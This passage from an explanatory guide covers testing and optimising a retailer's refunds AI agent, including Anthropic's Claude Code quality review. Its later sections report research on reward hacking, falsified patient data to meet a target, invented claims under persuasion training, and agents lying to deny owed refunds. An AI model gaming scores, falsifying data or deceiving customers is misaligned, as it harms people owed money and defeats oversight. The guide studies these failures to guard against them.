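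| 5. Release to a share | Gives randomly chosen customers the new version | Real reactions, and large harms | Small harms, at first |
| 6. Wait | Leaves both versions alone until the planned sample is complete | Small rises in a guard measure | Effects that take months, such as customers who never come back |
| 7. Widen or reverse | Moves everyone to the new version, or back to the old one | Problems of volume, such as a queue for staff | Harm already done, since a reversal can't recall a letter |

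### Before a customer sees the change

Freezing a version requires saving more than the system prompt, because some of an agent's settings are defaults that nobody at the company chose. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* tells developers to record the effort level used everywhere they call the model, "including defaults", along with the prompt, the tools and any software that reads the output. If the vendor won't let the retailer freeze the harness, the retailer should rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of relying on last month's results, so that any vendor update affects both.

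The target evaluation would consist mostly of late returns, and the guard evaluation of refunds that the retailer owes, such as the one for the 52-day-old kettle. The general evaluation covers tasks the change shouldn't affect, such as order tracking and letters to angry customers. It is the easiest to skip because nobody expects it to show anything. It should also include a comparison of word counts, which might have exposed OpenAI's goblins early.

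In the replay, staff only need to read the cases where the two versions decide differently. Suppose they differ on 900 of last month's 10,000 requests. Of these, 700 are very late returns, where the difference is intentional because the new version refuses them or sends them to staff. Reading the other 200 takes ten hours at three minutes each. Some of those differences will be due to chance, so the retailer should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ in 150 cases, the new version has probably changed little beyond the late returns.

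The main weakness of a replay is that the customer's side of the conversation is fixed. If the new version asks for a photograph where the old one gave a refund, the log has no customer reply to that request. A second language model can play the customer, but it may be more patient than a real one. A replay also can't show whether customers will start to describe unwanted coats as faulty once they learn that faulty coats still qualify for a refund.

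### Anthropic's review of Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model. The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, so products that companies built with it could have had the same problems. Developers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

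#### The effort cut

Anthropic set Claude Code's default effort to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic cut the default to medium, because its tests had shown that medium gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks.

Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic responded with notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium, the default, so the choice of default mattered far more than the option to change it. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the cut, which it now calls the wrong trade-off. The tests had measured the loss in quality but could not predict how much users would mind it.

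#### The fault that deleted reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and resuming a long session is expensive.

On 26 March Anthropic released an update that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to such a session. Because of a bug, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. The deletions also caused cache misses, which probably explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

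The update had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

#### The length limit

Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. When Anthropic released it on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

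During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

#### Why the changes hid one another

The changes affected different people at different times. The cut in effort affected everyone who had not picked an effort level, the deletion bug affected only people who returned to an idle session, and the length limit took effect on the same day a new model was released.

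Suppose a user often left sessions open over lunch. From 26 March, his agent was reasoning less and losing the reasoning it had done. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but the agent kept losing its earlier reasoning until the bug was fixed three days later, so he might have concluded that effort had not contributed to the problem. Six days after that fix, the length limit made the agent worse again. Across all users, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from normal variation in feedback. Releasing one change at a time, and leaving some users on the old version, would have made the causes much easier to separate.

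Users found it easier to measure the decline than to explain it. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that the agent used to research the code before editing it but had begun editing straight away. TechRadar's *AMD AI head slams Anthropic's coding tool after months of frustration* reports that she linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from view. Anthropic replied that the update changed only the display. The symptoms she described fit the three causes fairly well, but she dated the decline to around February, before any of them, so the review may not account for everything she saw.

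One user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with an agent directly, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later. The refunds agent is closer to the automated process, since nobody at the retailer watches most of its conversations.

#### The new safeguards

Anthropic announced several changes to its own procedure:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.
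- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model.
- Ablations of the prompt will continue, and new tools will make prompt changes easier to review.
- A change meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will get broader evaluations, a gradual release and a "soak period", a wait under observation before it goes further.
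- The internal code review tool will have access to more of the related code. When Anthropic tried this on the faulty update, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The broader evaluations directly address the length limit. Wider staff use of the public version would help catch bugs like the deletion of reasoning, though staff would encounter that one only if they left sessions idle. The effort cut is harder to guard against, because Anthropic knew about the loss of quality and misjudged its importance. In July 2026, Willison reported from a conversation with the Claude Code team that the team gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and releases only those that employees keep using. But most users had kept the medium default, so judging by continued use would have made the effort cut look like a success.

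### How long to wait

In the live test, the retailer assigns customers at random to the old or new version. It should assign customers and not single requests, so that nobody gets one policy on Monday and another on Thursday. A standard formula gives the number of requests that each version has to handle before the test can reliably show a difference between two rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

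Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two identical versions would produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square of their sum is 7.84.

For discretionary refunds, which should fall from 18% to 12%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1476 + 0.1056) / 0.06² ≈ 550

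For wrongful refusals, if they rise from 2% to 3%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

If the retailer splits its 10,000 monthly requests evenly, each version handles about 167 a day. The fall in discretionary refunds then shows after about 3 days, but the rise in wrongful refusals takes about 23. For nearly three weeks, the managers could see a clear success without being able to tell reliably whether more customers were being refused money they were owed. The gap in time comes mostly from the last term of the formula. The harm is a change of one percentage point, one-sixth the size of the intended change, so detecting it would take 36 times as many requests if the rates varied equally. Rare events vary less, so the ratio is about seven.

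Giving the new version a smaller share of the traffic exposes fewer customers but makes the test much longer.

| Change to detect | New version gets half the traffic | New version gets a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary refunds fall from 18% to 12% | 3 days | 8 days |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 6% | 2 days | 9 days |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 3% | 23 days | 74 days |

It makes sense to watch the first few days closely because, as the middle row shows, a disaster becomes apparent quickly. With a rise to 3%, the agent would wrongly refuse about 38 extra customers before the even split detected the rise, and about 25 before the smaller release did. The smaller release would spare 13 people but take seven weeks longer, and with a September start it would run into the holidays. The retailer could reasonably begin with a tenth for a week or so, to rule out disasters, and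 then move to half.

Managers can look at the results every day, but they should not stop the test the first time a difference looks significant. If they check the accumulating data ten times, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

Failing to find a significant rise in wrongful refusals is also weak evidence of safety. With 80% power, the test would miss a real rise to 3% one time in five. The managers asked for the rate to stay below 3%, so the retailer should calculate its 95% confidence interval. If the new version wrongly refuses 2% of 3,800 requests, the interval is about 1.6% to 2.4%, which meets their condition. If it wrongly refuses 2.6%, the interval is about 2.1% to 3.1%, and the test has to continue because the true rate could still be above 3%.

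The same arithmetic helps explain how a small drop in quality can go undetected through weeks of testing. If a new instruction lowers the share of test tasks an agent solves from 80% to 77%, the formula gives about 2,900 tasks per version to detect the drop. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number, because many tasks are easy or hard for both, but a few dozen would still be too few.

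### Counting the wrongful refusals

Staff have to find the wrongful refusals by hand. The old version would refuse about 760 of its 3,800 requests, and the new version would refuse about 950, since it also refuses very late returns. Checking all 1,710 refusals at three minutes each would take about 85 hours, more than staff spend in a month on the cases the agent sends them. Even with code to compare the dates, the retailer may want to use a language model as a grader.

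Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, measured how reliable such graders are. They work at Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly to help staff in contact centres. Three people judged 146 test answers without seeing the automated verdicts. On customer service questions, the best grader passed about 90% of the right answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. Another, which scored answers for relevance, passed 81% of each, so its verdicts were no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

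The 38% comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%. On general knowledge questions, the same grader passed only 10% of wrong answers. Organisations therefore have to measure a grader's errors on their own tasks.

Suppose the retailer's grader is about as good as Verint's best, flagging 60% of wrongful refusals and 10% of correct ones. The table shows the refusals it would flag in a month if one version handled all the traffic.

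| Version | Refusals | Wrongful refusals | Refusals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,000 | 200 | 300 |
| New, no more mistakes than before | 2,500 | 200 | 350 |
| New, with the rise to 3% | 2,500 | 300 | 400 |

The number of flags goes up by 50 even if the new version makes no extra mistakes, simply because there are more correct refusals for the grader to flag in error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for this bias with error rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled. For this grader:

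wrongful refusals = (flags − 0.1 × refusals) / (0.6 − 0.1)

The old version's 300 flags give (300 − 200) / 0.5 = 200, which is right. But the result depends heavily on the 0.1. If staff measured that rate on 100 correct refusals, they could easily get 0.07 or 0.13, and the estimate from the same 300 flags would then be about 300 or 85 wrongful refusals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labelled sample is small.

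Comparing the two versions is safer because the same error affects both. With those two faulty values, the estimated rise would be about 120 or 75 when the true rise is 100. This works only if the grader is equally accurate on both versions. If the new version words its refusals more confidently, the grader may pass more wrong refusals, so people should label a random sample from each version, including refusals that the grader did not flag.

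The retailer should freeze the grader as well as the agent. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether search results are relevant, and found that new versions misjudged some cases that earlier versions had judged correctly. If the grader's model changes during a test, a jump in flags may be due to that change rather than to the agent.

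### When the vendor replaces the model

The retailer can choose when to release an instruction but not when a model retires, which is the laboratory's decision. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) matched changes in public code on GitHub to the retirement dates of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the switches away from a retired model came after it had shut down. Many of the projects that switched late may not have been in active use, and only 40% of the late switches were clearly repairs. But some failures went unnoticed for weeks. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its error handling hid the model's shutdown.

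Few developers seem to have tested the replacement. In the messages accompanying the code changes, 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, although some developers may have run tests without mentioning them. Only 8% of the changes modified a prompt. Fine-tuned applications needed by far the most work, with a median of 693 added lines, compared with six for applications that only used prompts.

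Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most models. The retailer's live test takes 23 days and has to finish before the shutdown, because after that there is no old version to compare with. A 60-day notice therefore leaves 37 days for everything before the test.

#### How far a prompt carries over

Research on moving prompts between models gives mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested system prompts optimised for each of 11 models on the others. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and most transfers made no difference or did harm. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts for solving chess puzzles improved the average result in 31 of 49 transfers, worsened it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. Both studies measure whether a prompt optimised for one model helps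 another, but a company with a working prompt is more interested in whether it will keep working on a new model.

Verint's experience on that question is encouraging. Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku and found that its prompt worked "surprisingly well" on other models. They tried adapting it for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in several ways, by hand and with software, but none was clearly better across both test sets. Two of the automatically optimised prompts raised the model's score on Verint's own questions by seven or eight points, but the model also declined to answer about three times as often and did no better on general knowledge.

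The choice of model mattered more. With the same prompt, Nova Micro's accuracy on Verint's questions was about nine points lower than the old model's, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's was about 13 points higher. Two OpenAI models failed before this comparison because they could not reliably produce the required output format.

#### How far settings carry over

The laboratories' guides suggest that effort settings carry over less well. Anthropic's *Migration guide* calls Claude Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8, but tells developers to retest effort levels and notes that the token count for each level has changed since Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommended starting with the existing effort level and comparing it with the next level down.

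Some controls disappear altogether. Recent Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and GPT-6 models do not accept the setting when they reason. A company that had lowered the temperature to make its agent more consistent would need another method with these models.

Defaults also change between models. Opus 5 reasons unless developers turn reasoning off, whereas Opus 4.8 reasoned only on request. Opus 5 also writes longer replies, and lowering the effort setting does not reliably shorten them. It checks its own work without being told, so an old instruction to double-check can make it check too much. If the retailer had told its agent to recheck the policy before refusing a request, it would need to test that instruction again.

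OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, and more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. In a refunds agent, the extra questions could lead more people to abandon their requests. The worked example in a policy article of a coat accepted on day 40 might also influence decisions more than before.

Old prompts also tend to accumulate instructions that corrected a previous model's faults. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. That result is weak evidence about other kinds of work, and the length limit had also passed internal tests at first. OpenAI similarly advised starting with the smallest prompt that still performs the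 task for GPT-5.5.

Starting from scratch would be excessive for the retailer, given Verint's results. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a less laborious routine from the software company Tursio. Developers run a test set on the new model, rewrite only the prompts that fail, repeat until every test passes, and then check the current workload. Tursio says this cut a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

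For the refunds agent, the retests would be:

- Tool calls: whether the new model still produces lookups and payments in the format that the code expects.
- Effort: the evaluations at the current level, one level higher and one lower.
- Decisions: the six example cases, then the replay of last month's requests.
- Old instructions: an ablation of each line, starting with those written to correct the previous model.
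- Questions: how many the agent asks per conversation, and how many customers give up.
- The grader: its error rates on a new sample of refusals, because the new model will word them differently.

The cut-off in the payment code needs only a quick check that it still blocks a discretionary refund on day 45.

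## When software does the tuning

In the examples so far, people wrote every change to the refunds agent. Software can write them too, if the retailer gives it past requests and a score, such as the share of correct decisions or the money saved. The software tries a change, keeps it if the score rises, and then tries another. It can rewrite the prompt or train the model.

### Rewriting the prompt

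Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves prompts by trial and error. An organisation gives it a starting prompt, a set of examples, a scoring rule and a limit on the number of trial runs. The program then works in a loop:

1. It sets some examples aside for comparing prompts, and scores the starting prompt on them.
2. It runs a prompt on a few of the other examples and collects the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as "refused a customer whose kettle was faulty".
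3. A language model reads this material, works out what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt.
4. The program runs the revised prompt on the same few examples and discards it if the average score has not improved.
5. If the score has improved, the program tests the revision on the examples it set aside and adds it to a collection.
6. It picks a prompt from the collection and returns to step 2. When it reaches the limit on runs, it delivers the prompt with the best average on the set-aside examples.

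In step 6, GEPA can pick a prompt with a lower average if it is the best at something. Suppose one prompt decides nine requests out of ten correctly but refuses the refund for the faulty kettle, while another gets only six right, including the kettle. GEPA keeps both, and a later revision can build on either. In tests on four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the prompt with the highest current average.

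GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 across six tasks, including mathematics and answering questions from several documents. Reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9. GEPA needed about 3,900 trial runs per task on average, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. The refunds agent would receive 3,900 requests in less than half a month and 24,000 in nearly two and a half months. However, reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics, and GEPA gained less than two points on a test of following precise instructions.

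Later results suggest that the gains depend on how good the starting prompt is. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to revise a prompt that people had already refined, for a model that reviews another agent's tool calls. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another, and the new prompt was about 4.5 times as long.

A prompt can also fit its examples too closely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one round of tasks and 195 after a second. Much of the added text consisted of lessons about particular tasks, and the prompt from the first round transferred badly to the second. Similarly, the retailer might get a prompt with the right answer for one customer's kettle but no general rule about faults.

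Later versions of GEPA can change more than a single prompt. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) extends it to groups of agents, revising one agent's prompt at a time. *RoboPhD* (2026) cites a version from GEPA's developers that can also rewrite code and the agent's design.

A manager can at least read an optimised prompt, but Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the effect of a small change in wording may be hard to foresee. In one example, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA looked for harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a prompt for mathematics problems, and GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

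### Training on a score

Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a company's own score to train a model, with the same kind of training that gave OpenAI's models their goblins. In a common version, which Agrawal and colleagues used for their comparison, the model attempts the same request several times. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

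Suppose the score is the money saved, and a customer is owed €40 for the kettle. In three attempts the agent pays her, which saves nothing. In the fourth it falsely tells her that the guarantee has expired, which saves €40. The average score is €10, so the false refusal is €30 above average and each payment is €10 below. Training therefore makes the false refusal more likely, although nobody told the agent to refuse or lie.

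GEPA is easier to adopt than fine-tuning, because its code is public and it works with rented models through their ordinary interface.

Training can also make a model more likely to exploit gaps in a scoring rule, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a tool-use test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such gaps at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey treats this result as suggestive because the test covers a single family of models.

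### Two ways to save €24,000

If the average refund is €40, cutting discretionary refunds from 18% of requests to 12%, as the managers plan, saves €24,000 a month. Raising wrongful refusals from 2% to 8% saves the same amount.

| Per month | Now | Fewer discretionary refunds | More wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary refunds | 1,800 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 200 | 800 |
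| Refunds paid | 7,000 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Cost of refunds | €280,000 | €256,000 | €256,000 |

A score based on refund costs cannot distinguish the last two columns. Software that maximises the score will move towards whichever of the two changes it finds first, or towards a mixture of them.

Refusing every owed refund would be wrong, but it would save €208,000 a month, compared with €72,000 for refusing every discretionary one. The software also has no reason to stop at 12%. Once it has cut the discretionary refunds that are easy to identify, most of the remaining savings would come from refusing owed ones.

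The retailer's permission gates offer no protection here. They block payments, and a wrongful refusal is a payment that never happens.

A satisfaction score would have the opposite fault. *EAIR* (2026) models this with simulated service agents whose satisfaction score depends on how much money they pay out. Company policy caps the total compensation for each customer, but no software enforces the cap, so a customer can collect $100 in five $20 payments that are each permitted. A real case of the same kind was OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which rewarded users' approval and produced flattery.

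### Models trained to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for commercial or political success makes models less honest. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each text was based on a real product description, biography or article, which made invented claims easier to spot.

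The models wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people with different personalities, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In a second method they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked texts about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem before training and after the second method.

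| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

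Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

The increases are less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more misleading pitch in 300. The summary pairs this with a 6.3% gain in sales, but in the paper's tables the two figures come from different training methods. Dishonesty and success also did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

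The audiences were simulated, but the gain in sales seems to be real, because people who compared 925 pairs of Llama's pitches preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. El and Zou compared trained models with the originals, so some of the harm could come from fine-tuning in general. Training another copy on the losing pitches would help show how much.

#### A stronger result in 2026

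Wei, Desai and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They used 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and sent three messages to a larger model playing a juror, which gave a probability of conviction after each one. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could check whether the prosecutor had invented anything.

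With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller prosecutor and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In an 1804 case about a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The trained models also invented more when selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not practised.

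Logical arguments went along with larger shifts in belief, as did misrepresentation and pressure on the juror, so the reward did not specifically favour dishonesty. But because it measured only the shift, it did not discourage dishonest methods either. This is the same problem as with the two columns that each save €24,000.

Asking the models about their claims would not have been a reliable check. As training went on, they became worse at recognising which claims were invented, so some of the falsehoods were probably mistakes rather than lies.

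The sixfold increase came from small models, with another model as the juror, so it does not predict what a commercial refunds agent would do. But it shows how quickly dishonesty can grow when a score does not account for it, since these models had only 100 steps of training.

### Targets in the prompt

An organisation can create similar pressure without training, by telling an agent to reach a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated workplaces in which an agent has rules to follow and a target it cannot honestly meet. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit. MiniMax-M2.7 treated those results as probable typing errors and overwrote all 25.

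A revised version of the paper tested 12 models, most of them from 2026. The rate of deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of at least 25%. Newer models were not reliably better. Five of the nine product families improved, but the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5. Some of these changes could be due to chance.

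Small differences in the situation greatly changed the agents' behavior. Agents checking whether data met a statistical threshold manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A retailer could therefore get a reassuring result from a test worded only slightly differently from its own prompt. Li and colleagues designed the scenarios to tempt the agents, and language models judged the outcomes without human checks, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work.

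#### Denying what a customer is owed

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the refunds agent. It covers eight kinds of customer service, including retail refunds. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to check that it could correctly identify what the customer was owed. They then gave it a private business goal that favoured denying the claim, but did not tell it to lie.

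On average, 18 models lied in about a quarter of the conversations where the customer was owed something, but the rates varied widely. GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. GPT-5.5 had committed violations in a fifth of Li and colleagues' runs, so its perfect record here is another reason to test a model on the job it will do.

Complaints would be a poor way for the retailer to count such lies. Among the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers who started out distrustful caught 72% of the lies, but trusting customers caught only 32%. A company with loyal customers might hear about relatively few of its agent's false refusals.

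The study also has a result that contrasts with Wei and colleagues'. Training models to favour the company did not clearly increase lying under pressure, while training them to be honest reduced it. The training was light and used few conversations, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. Even so, optimising for a company's interests evidently does not make every model dishonest.

Telling an agent to make money may not be enough to cause misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated market, agents that simply maximised profit showed no misconduct. None contacted the rival firm it could have colluded with.

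### Agents that revise themselves

Some agents change as they work, without anyone starting an optimiser, and one common mechanism is memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions which received good feedback and look up similar ones when a new request arrives. If a refunds agent relied on customers' ratings, many of its stored interactions would probably be ones in which it gave generous refunds.

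*MemEvoBench* (2026) includes refund cases among the failures it tests for. An agent may remember giving full refunds for lost parcels and then fully refund a customer who signed for the delivery but is missing one accessory. Someone comparing versions of the system prompt would find no change.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found several kinds of deterioration, including weaker safety behaviour and insecure tools, in agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow. These problems appeared even in agents built on the best models of the time. Adding warnings to the prompt only partly helped.

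Self-improvement does not always increase reward hacking, so its effect needs to be measured in each case. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which software repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness and versions were selected by a numerical grade. On a kind of programming task that was not used in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% after 47 versions and 32% after 85. The rate for an agent designed by people was also 39%. The study could not identify which rewrites were responsible, so nobody can yet reproduce the improvement deliberately.

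### Keeping an optimiser within limits

The best protection is probably a better score. The retailer's staff could label 500 past requests, including the kettle and the customer of eight years, with the result they want, and have the optimiser maximise the share of correct decisions. Refusing the kettle refund would then lower the score. This is closer to how Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA, on tasks whose answers a program could check. But labelling takes time, and managers may still want the score to include money.

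#### Penalties and hard limits

A guard measure can serve as a penalty in the score. Wei and colleagues tested this by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic that a judge model found. After 200 training steps, the smaller model used 57% fewer of these tactics and the larger 55% fewer. The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. The average shift in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter, compared with roughly 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger without the penalty.

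Other remedies were less effective. Written guidance on acceptable tactics reduced the bad ones at first, but the effect faded during training. Sometimes a model listed the forbidden tactics correctly in its reasoning but still used them in its message. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it but barely changed how many bad tactics they used. The best results came from combining the penalty with guidance and practice on honest examples from a stronger model.

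The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The same judge model set the penalties and counted the tactics in the tests, so some of the apparent improvement could come from tactics that the model fails to detect.

A penalty must also be large enough to make up for the wrongful refusals that the grader misses. If each wrongful refusal saves the retailer €40 and its grader flags only 60% of them, the penalty per flag has to exceed €67 to make wrongful refusals unprofitable on average. Even then, if the grader always misses polite letters about expired guarantees, those letters will save €40 each with no penalty, and training will favour them.

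Unlike a penalty, a hard limit rejects any version that breaks it, whatever the saving. The retailer could discard every prompt that wrongly refuses 3% or more of its labelled requests. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two existing systems, HarnessX and Self-Harness, that check for such regressions before they adopt a change. Wei and colleagues' result concerns penalties, so it does not show how well a hard limit would work.

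Software that makes many attempts is also more likely to pass such a limit by luck. A prompt whose true rate of wrong refusals is 4% has about a 10% chance of staying below 3% on a sample of 500 requests. If an optimiser tried 20 such prompts and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be nearly 90%.

#### Fresh tests

The remedy for lucky passes is a held-out audit, in which the retailer tests the winning version on requests that the optimiser never used. There is good evidence that such audits find problems. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) used more realistic tests to check the scores that coding agents were optimising. The score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of attempts to speed up one kind of code, and in 46.8% of attempts on a second set of problems.

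An audit only reports the damage, and it stays independent only if nobody feeds its results back to the optimiser. If the retailer has the software keep trying until a version passes, the audit gradually becomes part of the score the software is optimising, so each new round needs new requests. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the further question of whether an earlier evaluation is still sufficient once the rules on what an agent may do have changed.

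#### What the software may edit

The retailer can let an optimiser rewrite the instructions on returns but keep it away from the payment code, the labelled requests and the grader. This prevents the crudest kind of cheating. The clinical trial agent could falsify 25 patients' results only because it had write access to the files that determined whether it met its target.

Feedback needs protection as well. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that prompt optimisers were fairly robust to manipulated queries but much more vulnerable to manipulated feedback. If the retailer passed customers' comments to GEPA as feedback, a customer could use a comment to try to change the agent's refund policy.

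Little direct evidence shows how much such limits help. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tested one version of GEPA that could edit only prompts and another that could also edit code. The second failed to produce a working candidate in the first round, so the study could not compare them further. Allowing edits only to the prompt would not have prevented the refund problem, since a single sentence in a prompt can make an agent refuse more people.

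#### Human approval

None of these studies tests whether people who approve each revision would catch a harmful one. The trivia about honey and dolphins suggests that reading the new wording is not enough, and a 195-line prompt would tire most readers. Approval should work better if reviewers see how the revision changes the agent's behavior.

Suppose the optimiser produces a prompt that saves the full €24,000 by refusing 600 more requests a month. Staff could replay last month's requests and read 50 of the new refusals, chosen at random, which takes two and a half hours. They would see whether the saving came from cutting discretionary refunds or from refusing customers who were owed their money. Even if only one new refusal in ten were wrong, they would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in the sample. A version that passes can then go through the same gradual release as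 a change that a person wrote.

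## Who may change what, and who answers for it

If the refunds agent wrongly refuses a customer, the retailer is responsible, no matter who wrote the instruction. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The retailer therefore has good reason to decide which employees may change which settings, and who can stop them.

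### Dividing the authority

Who is in charge of a setting should depend on how much harm a bad value could do before anyone noticed, and whether the retailer could undo it. The kind of control is a poor guide, because editing a sentence in the system prompt takes the same few seconds whether it concerns the greeting or faulty kettles. Using those two tests, the retailer might divide the settings like this.

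| Who decides | Settings | Approved range |
|---|---|---|
| The team leader alone | Tone and length of letters, effort level | Three tones, two lengths and two effort levels that have passed the guard evaluations |
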